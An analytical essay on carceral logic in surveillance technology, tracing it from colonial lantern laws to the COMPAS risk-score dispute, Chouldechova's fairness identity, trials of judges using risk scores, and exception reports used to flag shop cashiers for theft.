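# Carceral logic in surveillance technology, and the claim that the technology is neutral

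## What carceral logic means and where the idea comes from

Carceral logic means managing people as a prison does, whether or not they are in one. Scholars of race and technology apply the phrase to shops, warehouses, care work and city streets where employers or officials treat people as suspects, track them continuously, rank them by risk and punish deviations. They add that this treatment affects Black and other racialised people most severely, and that the organisations running the systems defend them as neutral methods.

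The complaint that surveillance treats people like prisoners is older than the phrase "carceral logic". In the early twentieth century, opponents of the time clock in American department stores called it "an invention of the devil to check prisoners into their cells at night", and no way to check "honorable boys and girls into their jobs". The historian Susan Porter Benson recorded the line in her study of saleswomen, and Madison Van Oort repeats it in *Frictions in the Future of Work* (2023), in a short history of how retailers have watched their staff. Nothing in Van Oort's account suggests that the clock came from prisons. The opponents felt insulted because an employer who stamps every arrival assumes that some of the staff would lie about theirs. They accepted the clock for prisoners but not for honourable people, whereas many later critics object to both.

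It helps to consider the four parts of the definition separately, because many ordinary workplaces have one or two of them. Suspicion means people have to clear themselves before anyone has a particular reason to doubt them. Tracking is a running record of where they are and what they do. Ranking sorts them by expected trouble, often with a risk score, which estimates how likely a person is to have a given recorded outcome, such as an arrest or a flagged transaction. Punishment is whatever follows a deviation, such as a lost shift, a dismissal, or a return to jail. A hospital that logs every dose a nurse gives is tracking her, and may be doing nothing more. The carceral label starts to fit when the hospital keeps the log because it expects theft, uses it to rank nurses, and disciplines those ranked as the highest risk.

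Any such ranking produces false positives, meaning people or events that the system wrongly flags. Suppose a retailer has 1,000 cashiers, ten of whom steal, and its software flags nine of the thieves along with 50 honest cashiers. The software is right about 949 of the 1,000 cashiers, but 50 of the 59 it flags are honest. Where managers presume guilt, those 50 have to prove their innocence.

A "racialised" person is someone whom institutions or other people treat as belonging to a race, with consequences for how that person fares. The word implies that race comes from this treatment rather than from the body, which is why these scholars can say that a monitoring system helps to make race rather than merely recording it.

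### From the lantern laws to the New Jim Code

Writers on surveillance had long used the prison as their model. Jeremy Bentham designed the Panopticon in 1786 as a prison where inmates could not tell whether anyone was watching them, so that they would police themselves. The philosopher Michel Foucault later made it the symbol of modern power in general. The sociologist Gary Marx wrote of a "maximum-security society", in which techniques once confined to the prison are used on everyone and some groups live under "categorical suspicion" because of who they are.

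Simone Browne objected that this tradition had left out slavery. Her *Dark Matters* (2015) traces present-day surveillance to the methods that slaveholders and colonial governments used to control Black life. She sets Bentham's drawing beside the 1789 plan of the slave ship *Brooks*. The pairing has some historical basis, since Greene notes in *Digital Dark Matters*, a review of the book, that Bentham sketched the Panopticon on a journey during which he sailed with eighteen enslaved young women below the hatches.

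Browne's central term is racializing surveillance, which means monitoring that draws and enforces racial boundaries. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters*, she adds that this monitoring often leads to discriminatory treatment and that its practices vary with time and place.

New York's lantern laws are the example closest to street policing. In 1712 a group of enslaved New Yorkers set a fire and killed people who came towards it. In *Letters of 1712 Slave Revolt*, the colony's governor, Robert Hunter, reported nine dead, twenty-seven people condemned and twenty-one executed. He could find no motive except "hard usage" by the rebels' masters. The following March the city's Common Council barred enslaved Black and Indigenous people over fourteen from being on the streets more than an hour after sunset without a lantern and a lit candle in it. The penalty was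 thirty-nine lashes, if the owner wished it.

A later version, *A Law for Regulating Negroes and Slaves in the Night Time*, survives in full. The council's clerk, Will. Sharpas, signed it in April 1731. It allowed any subject of the king to seize an enslaved person who had no light, and the captive stayed in jail until the owner paid the captor four shillings. Enslaved people needed no lantern if they were with their master or a white member of the household, and up to three on their owner's business could share one. The ordinance covered only enslaved people, although some summaries, including Greene's, extend it to all Black and Indigenous residents. The difference may have been small in practice, since anyone hoping to collect the four shillings would have had to guess a stranger's legal status, probably from skin color.

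Suspicion of a whole category of people is plainly there, as is punishment, and the candle is a crude means of tracking. Ranking is missing, but it appears in other records of slavery. The *Book of Negroes*, a British ledger of 1783, listed some three thousand formerly enslaved people leaving New York and graded them with phrases such as "nearly worn out" and "stout labourer". The ledger also helped the people it listed. Greene recounts that people fought to get into it because an entry secured their passage out.

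Written passes controlled enslaved people's movement by day. Under a colonial New Jersey act in the Rutgers collection of the state's early laws, anyone who found an enslaved person ten miles from home without written permission could whip them up to twenty times on the spot and collect five shillings from the owner. Before Browne treated such papers as technology, Christian Parenti's *The Soft Cage* (2003) had called the pass, the armed patrol and the wanted poster the "information technologies" of the plantation, according to Socialist Worker.

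In her book, Browne says cautiously that slavery's devices "anticipate" the surveillance of racialised people today. She went further in *The Surveillance of Blackness*, an interview with Garcia-Rojas, where she said the lantern laws provided the "legal framework" for stop-and-frisk, the police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. Supporting this stronger claim would require a chain of statutes, court rulings or police manuals, and the interview includes none. Greene takes the more modest reading. He sees no direct line of technical development from lanterns to ankle bracelets, only a persistence in the methods institutions use to tell groups apart and value them differently. Bookkeeping may offer a firmer link, because claims about it can be checked against account books and managers' manuals. Jefferson (2022), in *Information Technology, Surveillance, and Race in the US*, credits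 the historian Caitlin Rosenthal with showing that the close recording of enslaved workers' output later became characteristic of factory discipline.

Browne also links the idea to workplace surveillance through lectures that the psychiatrist and anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon gave in Tunis in the late 1950s. Fanon discussed punch clocks in factories and closed-circuit cameras in American department stores. He observed that the cameras monitored sales clerks as well as possible thieves, and he listed insomnia, fatigue and accidents among the effects of workplace surveillance. Browne renders his term for this surveillance as "control by quantification."

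The sociologist Ruha Benjamin applied the argument to software in two books published in 2019. In one of them, *Race After Technology*, she coined the term "New Jim Code", after Michelle Alexander's *The New Jim Crow*, which describes mass imprisonment as the successor to legal segregation. In a talk on the book at the research institute Data & Society, Benjamin defined the term as "innovation that enables social containment" while seeming less unjust than earlier discrimination. The term covers designs that openly amplify racial hierarchy, designs that reproduce it by ignoring it, and designs that are meant to repair bias but deepen it.

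Her example in the talk was a hospital algorithm that chose patients for extra care. It did not use race, but it predicted cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients incur lower costs on average, for reasons that include racism, so the algorithm passed over many who were sicker than the white patients it selected. Predicting need directly would have more than doubled the number of Black patients enrolled. The case is strong evidence that a race-blind rule can discriminate, but it is not evidence of carceral logic, since no one was a suspect or being punished. The New Jim Code is a broader idea that includes systems that don't resemble a prison.

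The second book, *Captivating Technology* (Benjamin, 2019), collects essays by historians, sociologists and others, including Van Oort's study of clothing shops. It argues directly that tools first built for policing and prisons have spread to hospitals, schools, banks and shopping malls. The record is more mixed, because some tools moved from prisons to shops while others began in shops and homes. The cameras Fanon discussed were already pointed at shop clerks in the 1950s. Browne told Garcia-Rojas that the first home security system with closed-circuit television came from Marie Van Brittan Brown, a Black nurse in Queens who worked nights and found the police slow to respond. She and her husband designed it in 1966 and received the patent in 1969.

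### Abolitionists, reformers and defenders

Abolitionists want to replace prisons, policing and the tools that extend them, and do not think improving them will help. The philosopher Dasha Pruss and the lawyer Petra Molnar write that carceral AI, whatever its "rhetoric of reform", does the most harm to "communities of color, immigrants, people with disabilities, and poor people" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction and Punishment* notice, 2024). Pruss writes in Inquest that such systems expand punishment under the guise of scientific rigour. Pruss and Molnar's report recommends ending funding for the technology and paying for community-led care instead, according to AUCD's *Prediction and Punishment* (2025) summary.

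On this view, the fault lies in the job the technology does, not in its error rate. Scannell, in *This Is Not Minority Report*, a chapter of *Captivating Technology*, argues that algorithms cannot "code out" race from American policing, because race was one of policing's founding techniques. If he is right, more accurate predictions only make the same institution more efficient. Few abolitionists object to computers as such. Benjamin insists that abolition means building as well as ending, and *AI for Abolition?* (2025) describes researchers working with abolitionist organisers on a way to evaluate language models for the organisers' own use.

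Reformers think the tools can be made accurate, accountable or at least useful to the people they are used on, though they are often scathing about the results so far. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Minding the Machines* (2024) notes that officials presented both electronic tagging and risk scores as cures for over-imprisonment, and that neither has come close to curing it. It still allows that AI "could prove liberatory", provided people first settle the questions of value themselves.

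Some of the best support for reform comes from formerly incarcerated people. In *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026), participants cared more about navigating the system than about escaping its power. They wanted tools that would help them understand the rules and see their own progress, so the paper recommends that designers move away from risk assessment. An abolitionist can fairly reply that a study about technologies for parole takes parole as given. Even so, the finding makes it hard to assume that people who have been in prison all want the same thing.

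Defenders of surveillance technology point first to its purpose. Browne herself quotes the sociologist David Lyon, who holds that organisations mostly adopt surveillance for efficiency, productivity, welfare, health or safety, and that social control is "seldom a motivation". Retailers do lose stock and wages to dishonest staff. They buy fingerprint clocks to stop workers from clocking in for absent friends, and till software to catch cashiers who slip discounts to people they know. Defenders make a better argument when they compare the software with what it replaced. Benson's department stores had store detectives and spying floor managers, and later chains hired mystery shoppers to inspect staff unannounced. A program that applies one rule to every cashier leaves less room for prejudice than a detective did, and without it stores would go back to relying on hunches.

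That argument is a strong reply to anyone who imagines a trusting past, but it does not settle the matter. Browne defines racializing surveillance by what it does, not by what its owners intend, and a system installed out of a sincere wish to cut losses can still wrongly accuse one group more than another. The Browns' invention shows that a camera is not carceral in itself and that Black householders have had good reasons to want one. But Marie Van Brittan Brown pointed her camera at her own front door and decided who saw the picture, while a cashier has no such control over the camera at the till.

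### Work is not prison

The obvious objection to using carceral vocabulary for workplaces is that workers can leave. McErlean, Sum and colleagues (2025) concede this at the outset of *Examining Solidarity Against AI-Enabled Surveillance*, although they want workers and people caught up in the prison system to unite against surveillance. They say they are not conflating the two groups' situations, because prisoners must submit to monitoring while workers can generally escape it, for instance by quitting.

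Prison surveillance also differs from surveillance by employers and shops in other ways. *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time* (2026) reports interviews with seventeen formerly incarcerated people and relatives, who described pervasive surveillance and shifting, arbitrary censorship that strained their ties with family and community. Seventeen people cannot represent the whole American prison system, but what they describe is much more severe than an employer reading the work email of staff who go home each evening. A shop cannot imprison anyone, and critics who write as though it could make their argument easy for the technology's defenders to rebut.

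An employer can apply all four parts of carceral logic without walls, and the right to quit limits the harm only to the extent that workers are able to leave and leaving ends the matter. McErlean and colleagues point to research by the sociologist Naomi Sugie finding that people coming out of prison often depend on irregular, temporary work. In gig work, apps closely monitor and direct workers. A parolee whose release conditions include holding a job cannot quit as freely as a student with a summer job can. A worker who quits after being accused of theft may still face the accusation when she looks for another job, if the employer shared it.

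To show more than resemblance, critics need specific kinds of evidence. Evidence of common descent would include patents, sales brochures or contracts in which a vendor adapts a police product for shops, or records of managers bringing procedures over from policing. Common use is easier to document, and McErlean and colleagues have begun collecting press reports of products that turn up in both settings. Records passed between an employer and the police would show that the two systems are connected, not just similar. To support the claim of racial bias, critics need to compare workers in the same job, in stores with similar losses, and find that racialised workers face more checks, more false positives or harsher penalties. Critics who assert both a link to prisons and racial bias have to prove each separately, because neither a shared vendor nor a racial gap in dismissals is evidence for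 both.

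## How the claim of neutrality is made, and how to test it

When critics accuse a risk score of racial bias, its defenders are likely to reply that it applies one technical rule to everyone and does not use race. This claim of neutrality rests on several design choices. The designer leaves race out of the inputs, picks an outcome that an institution already records, such as arrest, and checks the score against more records of the same kind. Officials apply the score to everyone alike, and the vendor leaves the decision to whoever reads it. None of these choices is absurd, which helps explain why the claim persuades people, but each can be tested.

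### Leaving race out

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that risk scores in criminal justice do not take race as an input. The usual inputs are age, criminal history, pending charges and employment. Age is a proxy for race, meaning a permitted input that carries some information about it, because Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Postcode is another proxy.

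The best-known score, COMPAS, comes from Northpointe, now equivant, and starts from a questionnaire of 137 items. The company told ProPublica for *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation, that education and employment were among the factors, but it kept the calculation secret. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later objected that most of the 137 items measure people's needs and play no part in the risk score. Both statements may be true, and a defendant cannot find out which answers counted against him. Parole scores often use housing and neighbourhood as well. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* gives the example of a parolee whose stable, supportive home a model could mark as high risk simply because the area is poor.

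A defender can fairly answer that past arrests do predict future arrests, and that removing every input correlated with race would leave few to use. Leaving out a trait such as sex can also do harm. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years, but only 48 per cent of the women did, so the same label overstated the women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

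To judge whether a score is fair, a tester has to know how people behaved and compare the scores of those who behaved alike, because the list of inputs cannot settle the question.

### Frederick Hoffman and the prison census

Nobody has a list of everyone who broke the law, so designers use a recorded outcome instead. Statisticians were drawing conclusions about race from such records long before computers. In 1896 Frederick Hoffman, statistician to the Prudential Insurance Company, published *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro*, which argued that inborn traits were driving Black Americans towards extinction. He offered his German nationality as a guarantee of fairness, writing that it left him "fortunately free from a personal bias". He rested his case on "the plain language of the facts" (quoted by History News Network). One of those facts was that Black people made up about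 12 per cent of the population and 30 per cent of the prisoners in the 1890 census.

Kelly Miller, in *A Review of Hoffman's Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1897), accepted that Black Americans had the higher criminal record but disputed Hoffman's inference that race explained it. He quoted a Virginian, proud of his southern ancestry, who said that juries believed testimony against Black defendants that they would have rejected against white ones. Miller attributed most of the remaining gap to poverty and low social standing. He also used census figures to show that Hoffman's reasoning would make white immigrants the criminal race in some states. In Florida, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi, the few foreign-born whites were imprisoned at higher rates than Black residents. In Florida, the rates were 2,624 per million for foreign-born whites and 1,797 per million for Black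 residents.

Some of Miller's other comparisons are weaker. He pointed out that southern states with many Black residents had fewer prisoners per head than New York or California, then conceded that lax enforcement might explain the difference. To avoid this problem, he compared Washington with Boston, two cities whose police he thought equally strict, but he had to use arrests because he, like Hoffman, had no data on what people had actually done.

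The historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad tells this story in his book *The Condemnation of Blackness*. Racially motivated policing was already common by the 1890s, according to Harvard Magazine's *Profile of Harvard Kennedy School historian Khalil Gibran Muhammad* (2018), but white social scientists treated the resulting data as objective. Muhammad explains in the Zinn Education Project's interview *Lies We're Told About Crime* that after emancipation, white southerners passed the Black Codes, laws that made it a crime for freed people to try to choose their employers or take part in politics. Arrests and sentences under such laws became the crime statistics that Hoffman read a generation later.

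Muhammad objects that Hoffman treated crime among Black Americans as a racial trait but, in the same period, blamed similar numbers among white immigrants on inequality. He does not claim that every prisoner was innocent. He also describes a 1920s study by Anna Thompson for the Philadelphia Urban League, which found that Black residents were about 7 per cent of the city and 25 per cent of arrests. Thompson then looked at what the arrests were for, which is still one of the simplest ways to test a crime statistic. Most turned out to be for things like disorderly conduct, vagrancy or trespassing on the steps of their own homes.

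The designer of a modern risk score would normally reject Hoffman's theory of race, and does not need it because the score only has to predict. But the score predicts the kind of record that misled Hoffman.

### When a wrong score passes its test

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group commit an offence during the year. Police record 40 of the offenders in the first group and 20 in the second, perhaps because they patrol the first more heavily. A score built on those records puts the risk at 4 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second, although the true figure is 10 per cent in both. The score can produce this difference without using race as an input, as long as a permitted input such as postcode separates the groups.

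The designer then validates the score on the following year's records. If people and police behave as before, the files again hold 40 and 20, and the predictions match them exactly. With ten times as many records, the designer would only estimate the same false two-to-one ratio more precisely. Where police use the score to choose where they patrol, the error can reinforce itself.

Adding inputs to a risk score can make it worse at predicting behaviour. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares a simple and a complex score in a stylised mathematical model of behaviour and arrest. The complex score is always better at predicting arrests, but the simple score is sometimes better at predicting behaviour. The example above shows why, because postcode improves the forecast of who gets into the files but carries no information about who offends.

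A tester needs a second source of data on conduct to catch the error. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses national surveys to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to an arrest in each group, then divides recorded arrests by that rate. In the example, 40 divided by 0.4 and 20 divided by 0.2 both give 100, so the groups no longer differ. Real surveys give less precise rates. The paper studied people in Harris County who already had arrest records, and bias in the scores looked fairly modest when the paper compared people with similar arrest histories. But that comparison assumes police are equally likely to arrest an offender from either group, which the survey data contradict.

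The gap between arrest records and conduct varies by offence. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) notes that, for violent crime, the racial make-up of people arrested roughly matches that of offenders as reported by victims, while minorities run a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for violations. A score that predicts violent arrests therefore more plausibly measures conduct than one that predicts any arrest, though individual offenders may still face different risks of arrest even when the overall figures match.

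Where no second source exists, a tester can still estimate how much bias in the records would overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this with a parameter for the degree of bias, and shows that a score can look fair as a predictor of rearrest but be unfair as a predictor of reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest trusting studies more when they use outcomes that depend less on policing, such as failure to appear in court.

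### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

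| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the comparison | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: share of those with a medium or high score who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

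ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely to have been scored low. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had ignored the difference in base rates. The company argued that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who gets it, and by that measure the two groups were close: 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Northpointe also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones had inflated the false positives.

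ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* found that the gap widened when only high scores were counted. Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high risk. Black defendants were also 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after adjustment for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending.

In one reply, ProPublica wrongly stated that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. The last row of its own table contradicts this. ProPublica had misread the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a score changes the odds of reoffending, regardless of the starting odds.

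*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that the data also contained a processing mistake, which inflated the two-year reoffending rate. The rate was 45.1 per cent in ProPublica's file and 36.2 per cent with a proper cut-off date. The correction changes the predictive values that Northpointe relied on but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

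### What Chouldechova's identity proves

Each side had chosen a reasonable measure of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that arithmetic ties the two measures together:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the score fails to flag. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

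To apply the formula, suppose 500 out of 1,000 people will reoffend, so p is 0.5, and the score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4. It flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 300 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In a second group, 300 out of 1,000 people will reoffend, and the PPV and FNR are the same. The score flags 180 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent.

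When base rates differ and a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless every flag is correct. This applies to a judge's hunches as well as to software. Unequal false positive rates therefore do not prove that anyone built race into the formula, and Northpointe could not have satisfied ProPublica without giving up the measure it had used to defend itself.

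None of this settles which measure to prefer. Fairness, Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She imagines a court that gives the longer of two sentences to everyone who scores above a cut-off. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average gap between the groups equals the difference between the two sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a higher score adds a year in prison, the Broward figures imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve, on average, about two and a half months more than their white counterparts. If a higher score instead brings help in staying out of trouble, as some probation services intend, the same gap might benefit them.

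All the ways a designer could equalise error rates have drawbacks. Chouldechova calculates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white level, while keeping predictive values equal, would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 per cent. She leans towards letting the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Separate cut-offs would use race openly and abandon the single rule on which the claim of neutrality rests.

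The identity also takes the base rates as given, and in Broward County those rates are based on arrests. Chouldechova notes that American police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch one group's offenders more often than the other's, part of the difference in base rates that makes the conflict unavoidable comes from the police, and in the example of the two groups with 100 offenders each, the whole difference does.

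Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that a fairness correction can appear to reduce accuracy when errors are counted in rearrests, even though it need not make predictions of actual reoffending any worse. They also compared defendants who were alike in their other recorded characteristics and estimated that Black defendants get risk scores 12 to 19 per cent higher. They call this effect causal, but that depends on the records containing everything relevant, since any relevant difference missing from them would be mistaken for an effect of race. The article also describes ProPublica's Broward file as the training data for COMPAS, although the file covers people whom COMPAS had already scored. Its claim that common models worsen the bias in the data therefore applies better to models fitted to that file than to Northpointe's own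 formula.

A risk score can also pass a fairness test at six months and fail the same test at two years. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows COMPAS defendants month by month and at first finds no racial difference in reoffending among people in the same risk group. After about nine months, a difference appears in the low-risk group. The paper suggests this may reflect housing, jobs and social support after the score was given.

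### Judges with and without scores

Defenders of risk scores can accept most of this and still ask what judges do without them. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues produced the best-known answer in 2018. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the court in their data assigned cases at random to strict and lenient judges. The team could therefore learn from defendants whom lenient judges had released and strict ones would probably have jailed.

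Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge and were lenient with high-risk defendants accused of minor offences. In simulations, an algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly as failure to appear, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also reducing racial disparities.

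The numbers are impressive, and failure to appear is a better outcome to predict than arrest. But the team built its own machine-learning model and assumed that judges would obey it, while most courts use much simpler scores. Reviews have found that the accuracy of pretrial tools is between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Results from working courts are less impressive. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed the first randomised trial, which covered 1,891 cases. Some judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a score built from nine factors, and others did not. Those who saw it followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time, yet their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from the others', regardless of race or gender. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges'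 decisions did. Kleinberg's simulation therefore does not show that algorithms beat judges in general, since the result depends on the algorithm and the decision.

Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges. Some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they noticed violence or aggravating circumstances in the file. Others did worse, partly because they jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses hardly predicted misconduct.

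Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often departed from its advice. These departures were more lenient for defendants who were young, married or employed, while Black defendants got longer sentences than the score recommended. Defenders of the tool can cite this as bias that it would have restrained. But it also shows that "one rule for everyone" may mean little once people apply the rule selectively. With responsibility divided, the vendor can blame the judge, and the judge can cite the score. A company that sells theft-detection software to shops can likewise blame the store manager.

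The most encouraging experiment, *Better Together* (2025), comes from child protection. Call screeners in one county decided which reports of possible harm to investigate, some with access to an algorithm's risk score and some without. Access to the score reduced, and may have closed, the racial gap in investigations of children whom the algorithm rated low risk. The score may have given screeners something other than a stereotype to rely on. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that a score can lead officials to intrude less on Black families, and critics who say such tools always make disparities worse need to explain this result.

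Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects in criminal courts. Observational studies point to small reductions in imprisonment, but more than half of those in one review had a serious risk of bias.

### Accurate scores and unjust purposes

Abolitionists can accept every favourable figure above and still object. *AI for Abolition?* argues that blaming poor data for biased systems conceals the power relations behind their design. Cleaner data would help a court predict more accurately who will miss a hearing, but the court would still have to decide whether to lock that person up or send a reminder and pay the bus fare.

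A hypothetical case from Hoffman's period challenges the view that accuracy is enough. If a clerk in 1866 had been able to predict perfectly which freed people the police would arrest under the Black Codes, his list would have passed any validation test, since everyone on it would have been arrested. But the list would also have helped the sheriffs, and a more accurate list would have done more harm.

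Accuracy still matters. Defendants will face bail hearings this week whether or not abolitionists win the larger argument, and if a score could cut jailing by anything close to 41.9 per cent, refusing to use it would keep people in jail who could have gone home. So far that figure comes only from simulation, and the one randomised trial in a criminal court found that showing judges a score made no significant difference to their errors. On present evidence, abolitionists who reject these scores are giving up little. Their position would be much harder to defend if a trial showed that judges using a score released many more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new crimes.

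## Theft suspicion and the monitoring of shop workers

In 2014 the sociologist Madison Van Oort worked undercover in two of the world's largest fast-fashion stores, both in New York. Fast fashion is cheap, trendy clothing that retailers design, ship and replace quickly. Up to 2018 she also interviewed dozens of shop workers and activists and attended trade shows where technology companies sell to retailers. The research became a dissertation, *Wearing Out* (2018), an article, *The Emotional Labor of Surveillance* (2019), a chapter, "Employing the Carceral Imaginary", in Benjamin's *Captivating Technology*, and a book, *Worn Out* (2023).

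Two stores in one city are too small a sample to show how common a tool is, but working in them let Van Oort see how the tools work together and how managers behave when they don't know a researcher is listening.

### Scheduling software, fingerprint clocks and cameras

In *How Retailers Surveil and Exploit Workers in the Digital Age*, an MIT Press Reader interview about her book, Van Oort recalls that nearly every shop she applied to asked for "open availability" and cared more about her free hours than her experience. This was an effect of scheduling software, which forecasts demand and calculates how few people a store needs at any moment.

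Levy and Barocas (2018), in *Refractive Surveillance*, explain that once software predicts demand in 15-minute blocks, a manager can send a worker home after the lunch rush and bring her back for the evening. She loses the wages a fixed shift would have paid her for the slow afternoon, and she cannot take another job in between. Campaigners had won bans on on-call shifts by the time Van Oort started her job, but her manager still rang her at home several times to offer a shift that day, and grew annoyed when she declined.

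Van Oort argues that these schedules created the demand for fingerprint clocks. With a large part-time staff coming and going at odd hours, managers lost track of who worked for them, and she heard some ask passers-by, "Do you still work here?" A fingerprint clock keeps a record for them. Vendors promise that it will also stop "buddy punching", or clocking in for an absent friend.

Vendors sell finger-scan clocks as objective timekeeping, and the scan does make it hard for one worker to clock in for another. An exact record could also protect an honest worker from a manager who trims her hours. But the employer decides which minutes are paid. Large retailers often search staff for stolen goods after they clock out, and Van Oort says the search can add several unpaid minutes. At five minutes a shift, someone who works 200 shifts a year loses almost 17 hours' pay, even if the clock is accurate.

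Van Oort also cites a 2020 survey of 69 retailers by the National Retail Federation, the main American trade group. Use of mystery shoppers, mirrors and observation booths was falling, while use of visible cameras and exception reports was growing. The trend fits her explanation, though it would look much the same if software had become cheaper than people. Cameras have also become more useful to investigators, who once had to search hours of footage and can now open the clip attached to a suspicious sale.

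### How an exception report picks out a cashier

An exception report lists cashiers whose transactions differ from the norm, so that someone can investigate them for theft. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, these reports head the list of tools against internal theft that retailers named in a federation survey. The idea is sound, because a cashier can steal by voiding a sale and pocketing the customer's cash, and anyone who does this often will have an unusual number of voids.

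The retailer first has to decide what counts as unusual, most simply by setting a fixed limit. Oracle's software manual *Loss Prevention* gives the example of a 15 per cent discount limit, where the system flags a cashier who routinely goes well above it. Other products compare cashiers with one another using the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's figures spread around their average. If cashiers void 2 per cent of sales on average, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a cashier who voids 3.5 per cent is three standard deviations above the average.

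Another manual, StorePulse's *Loss Prevention*, sets out a complete risk score. It combines five measures, each running from about 0 for an average cashier to about 100 for one two or three standard deviations above average. A total of 67 or more puts the cashier in the red "high" band. The table shows the scores for a hypothetical honest cashier who runs the service desk, where she handles everyone else's mistakes, cancelled purchases and price disputes.

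| Measure | Weight | Her score | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voided transactions | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| Cancelled transactions | 25% | 100 | 25 |
| Manual price changes | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Drawer opened without a sale | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Negative adjustments | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 75 |

The worker is rated high risk because her manager assigned her to the service desk. StorePulse warns that service-desk staff will naturally have more voids and that the score is "a screening tool, not a verdict".

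Short shifts can produce false positives too. Suppose every cashier in a chain is honest and voids 2 per cent of sales over the long run. A part-timer who rings up only 50 sales in a week has nearly a 2 per cent chance of voiding four or more, a rate of at least 8 per cent. If the chain has 5,000 such part-timers, about 90 would reach that rate each week by chance, while a full-timer with 1,000 sales almost never would. Software can allow for the number of sales, but StorePulse's manual describes no such correction. Comparing colleagues also misses theft in a store where everyone steals at the same rate, because no one is an outlier.

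Some signals are only weak evidence of theft. Zebra Technologies' *Five Extremely Subtle Types of Internal Retail Fraud* (2020) recommends flagging cashiers whose scanning speed falls three standard deviations below the benchmark, because a slow cashier may be covering barcodes to pass goods to friends. She may also be new, tired or talkative, and the scan record can be accurate without showing the reason. The company tells retailers that data "cannot be manipulated", but concedes that a missed scan is hard to tell from "a simple, naive mistake".

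Agilence's *POS Exception Reporting*, a vendor's guide to the method, describes an investigation that begins when an analyst or manager receives the alert, along with the transaction, the employee's earlier cases and, on newer systems, the video. SAS's *Analytics at the till* advises retailers to follow up by having security staff or secret shoppers observe the cashier, and to check her social links for accomplices. It also notes that many voids and returns may mean she needs training. These precautions are sensible, but an honest cashier whose transactions looked unusual for a week by chance would also be watched covertly.

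None of this advice includes an independent count of false positives. The accounting firm EY says that exception reporting "tends to generate high false positives", but EY was selling an alternative.

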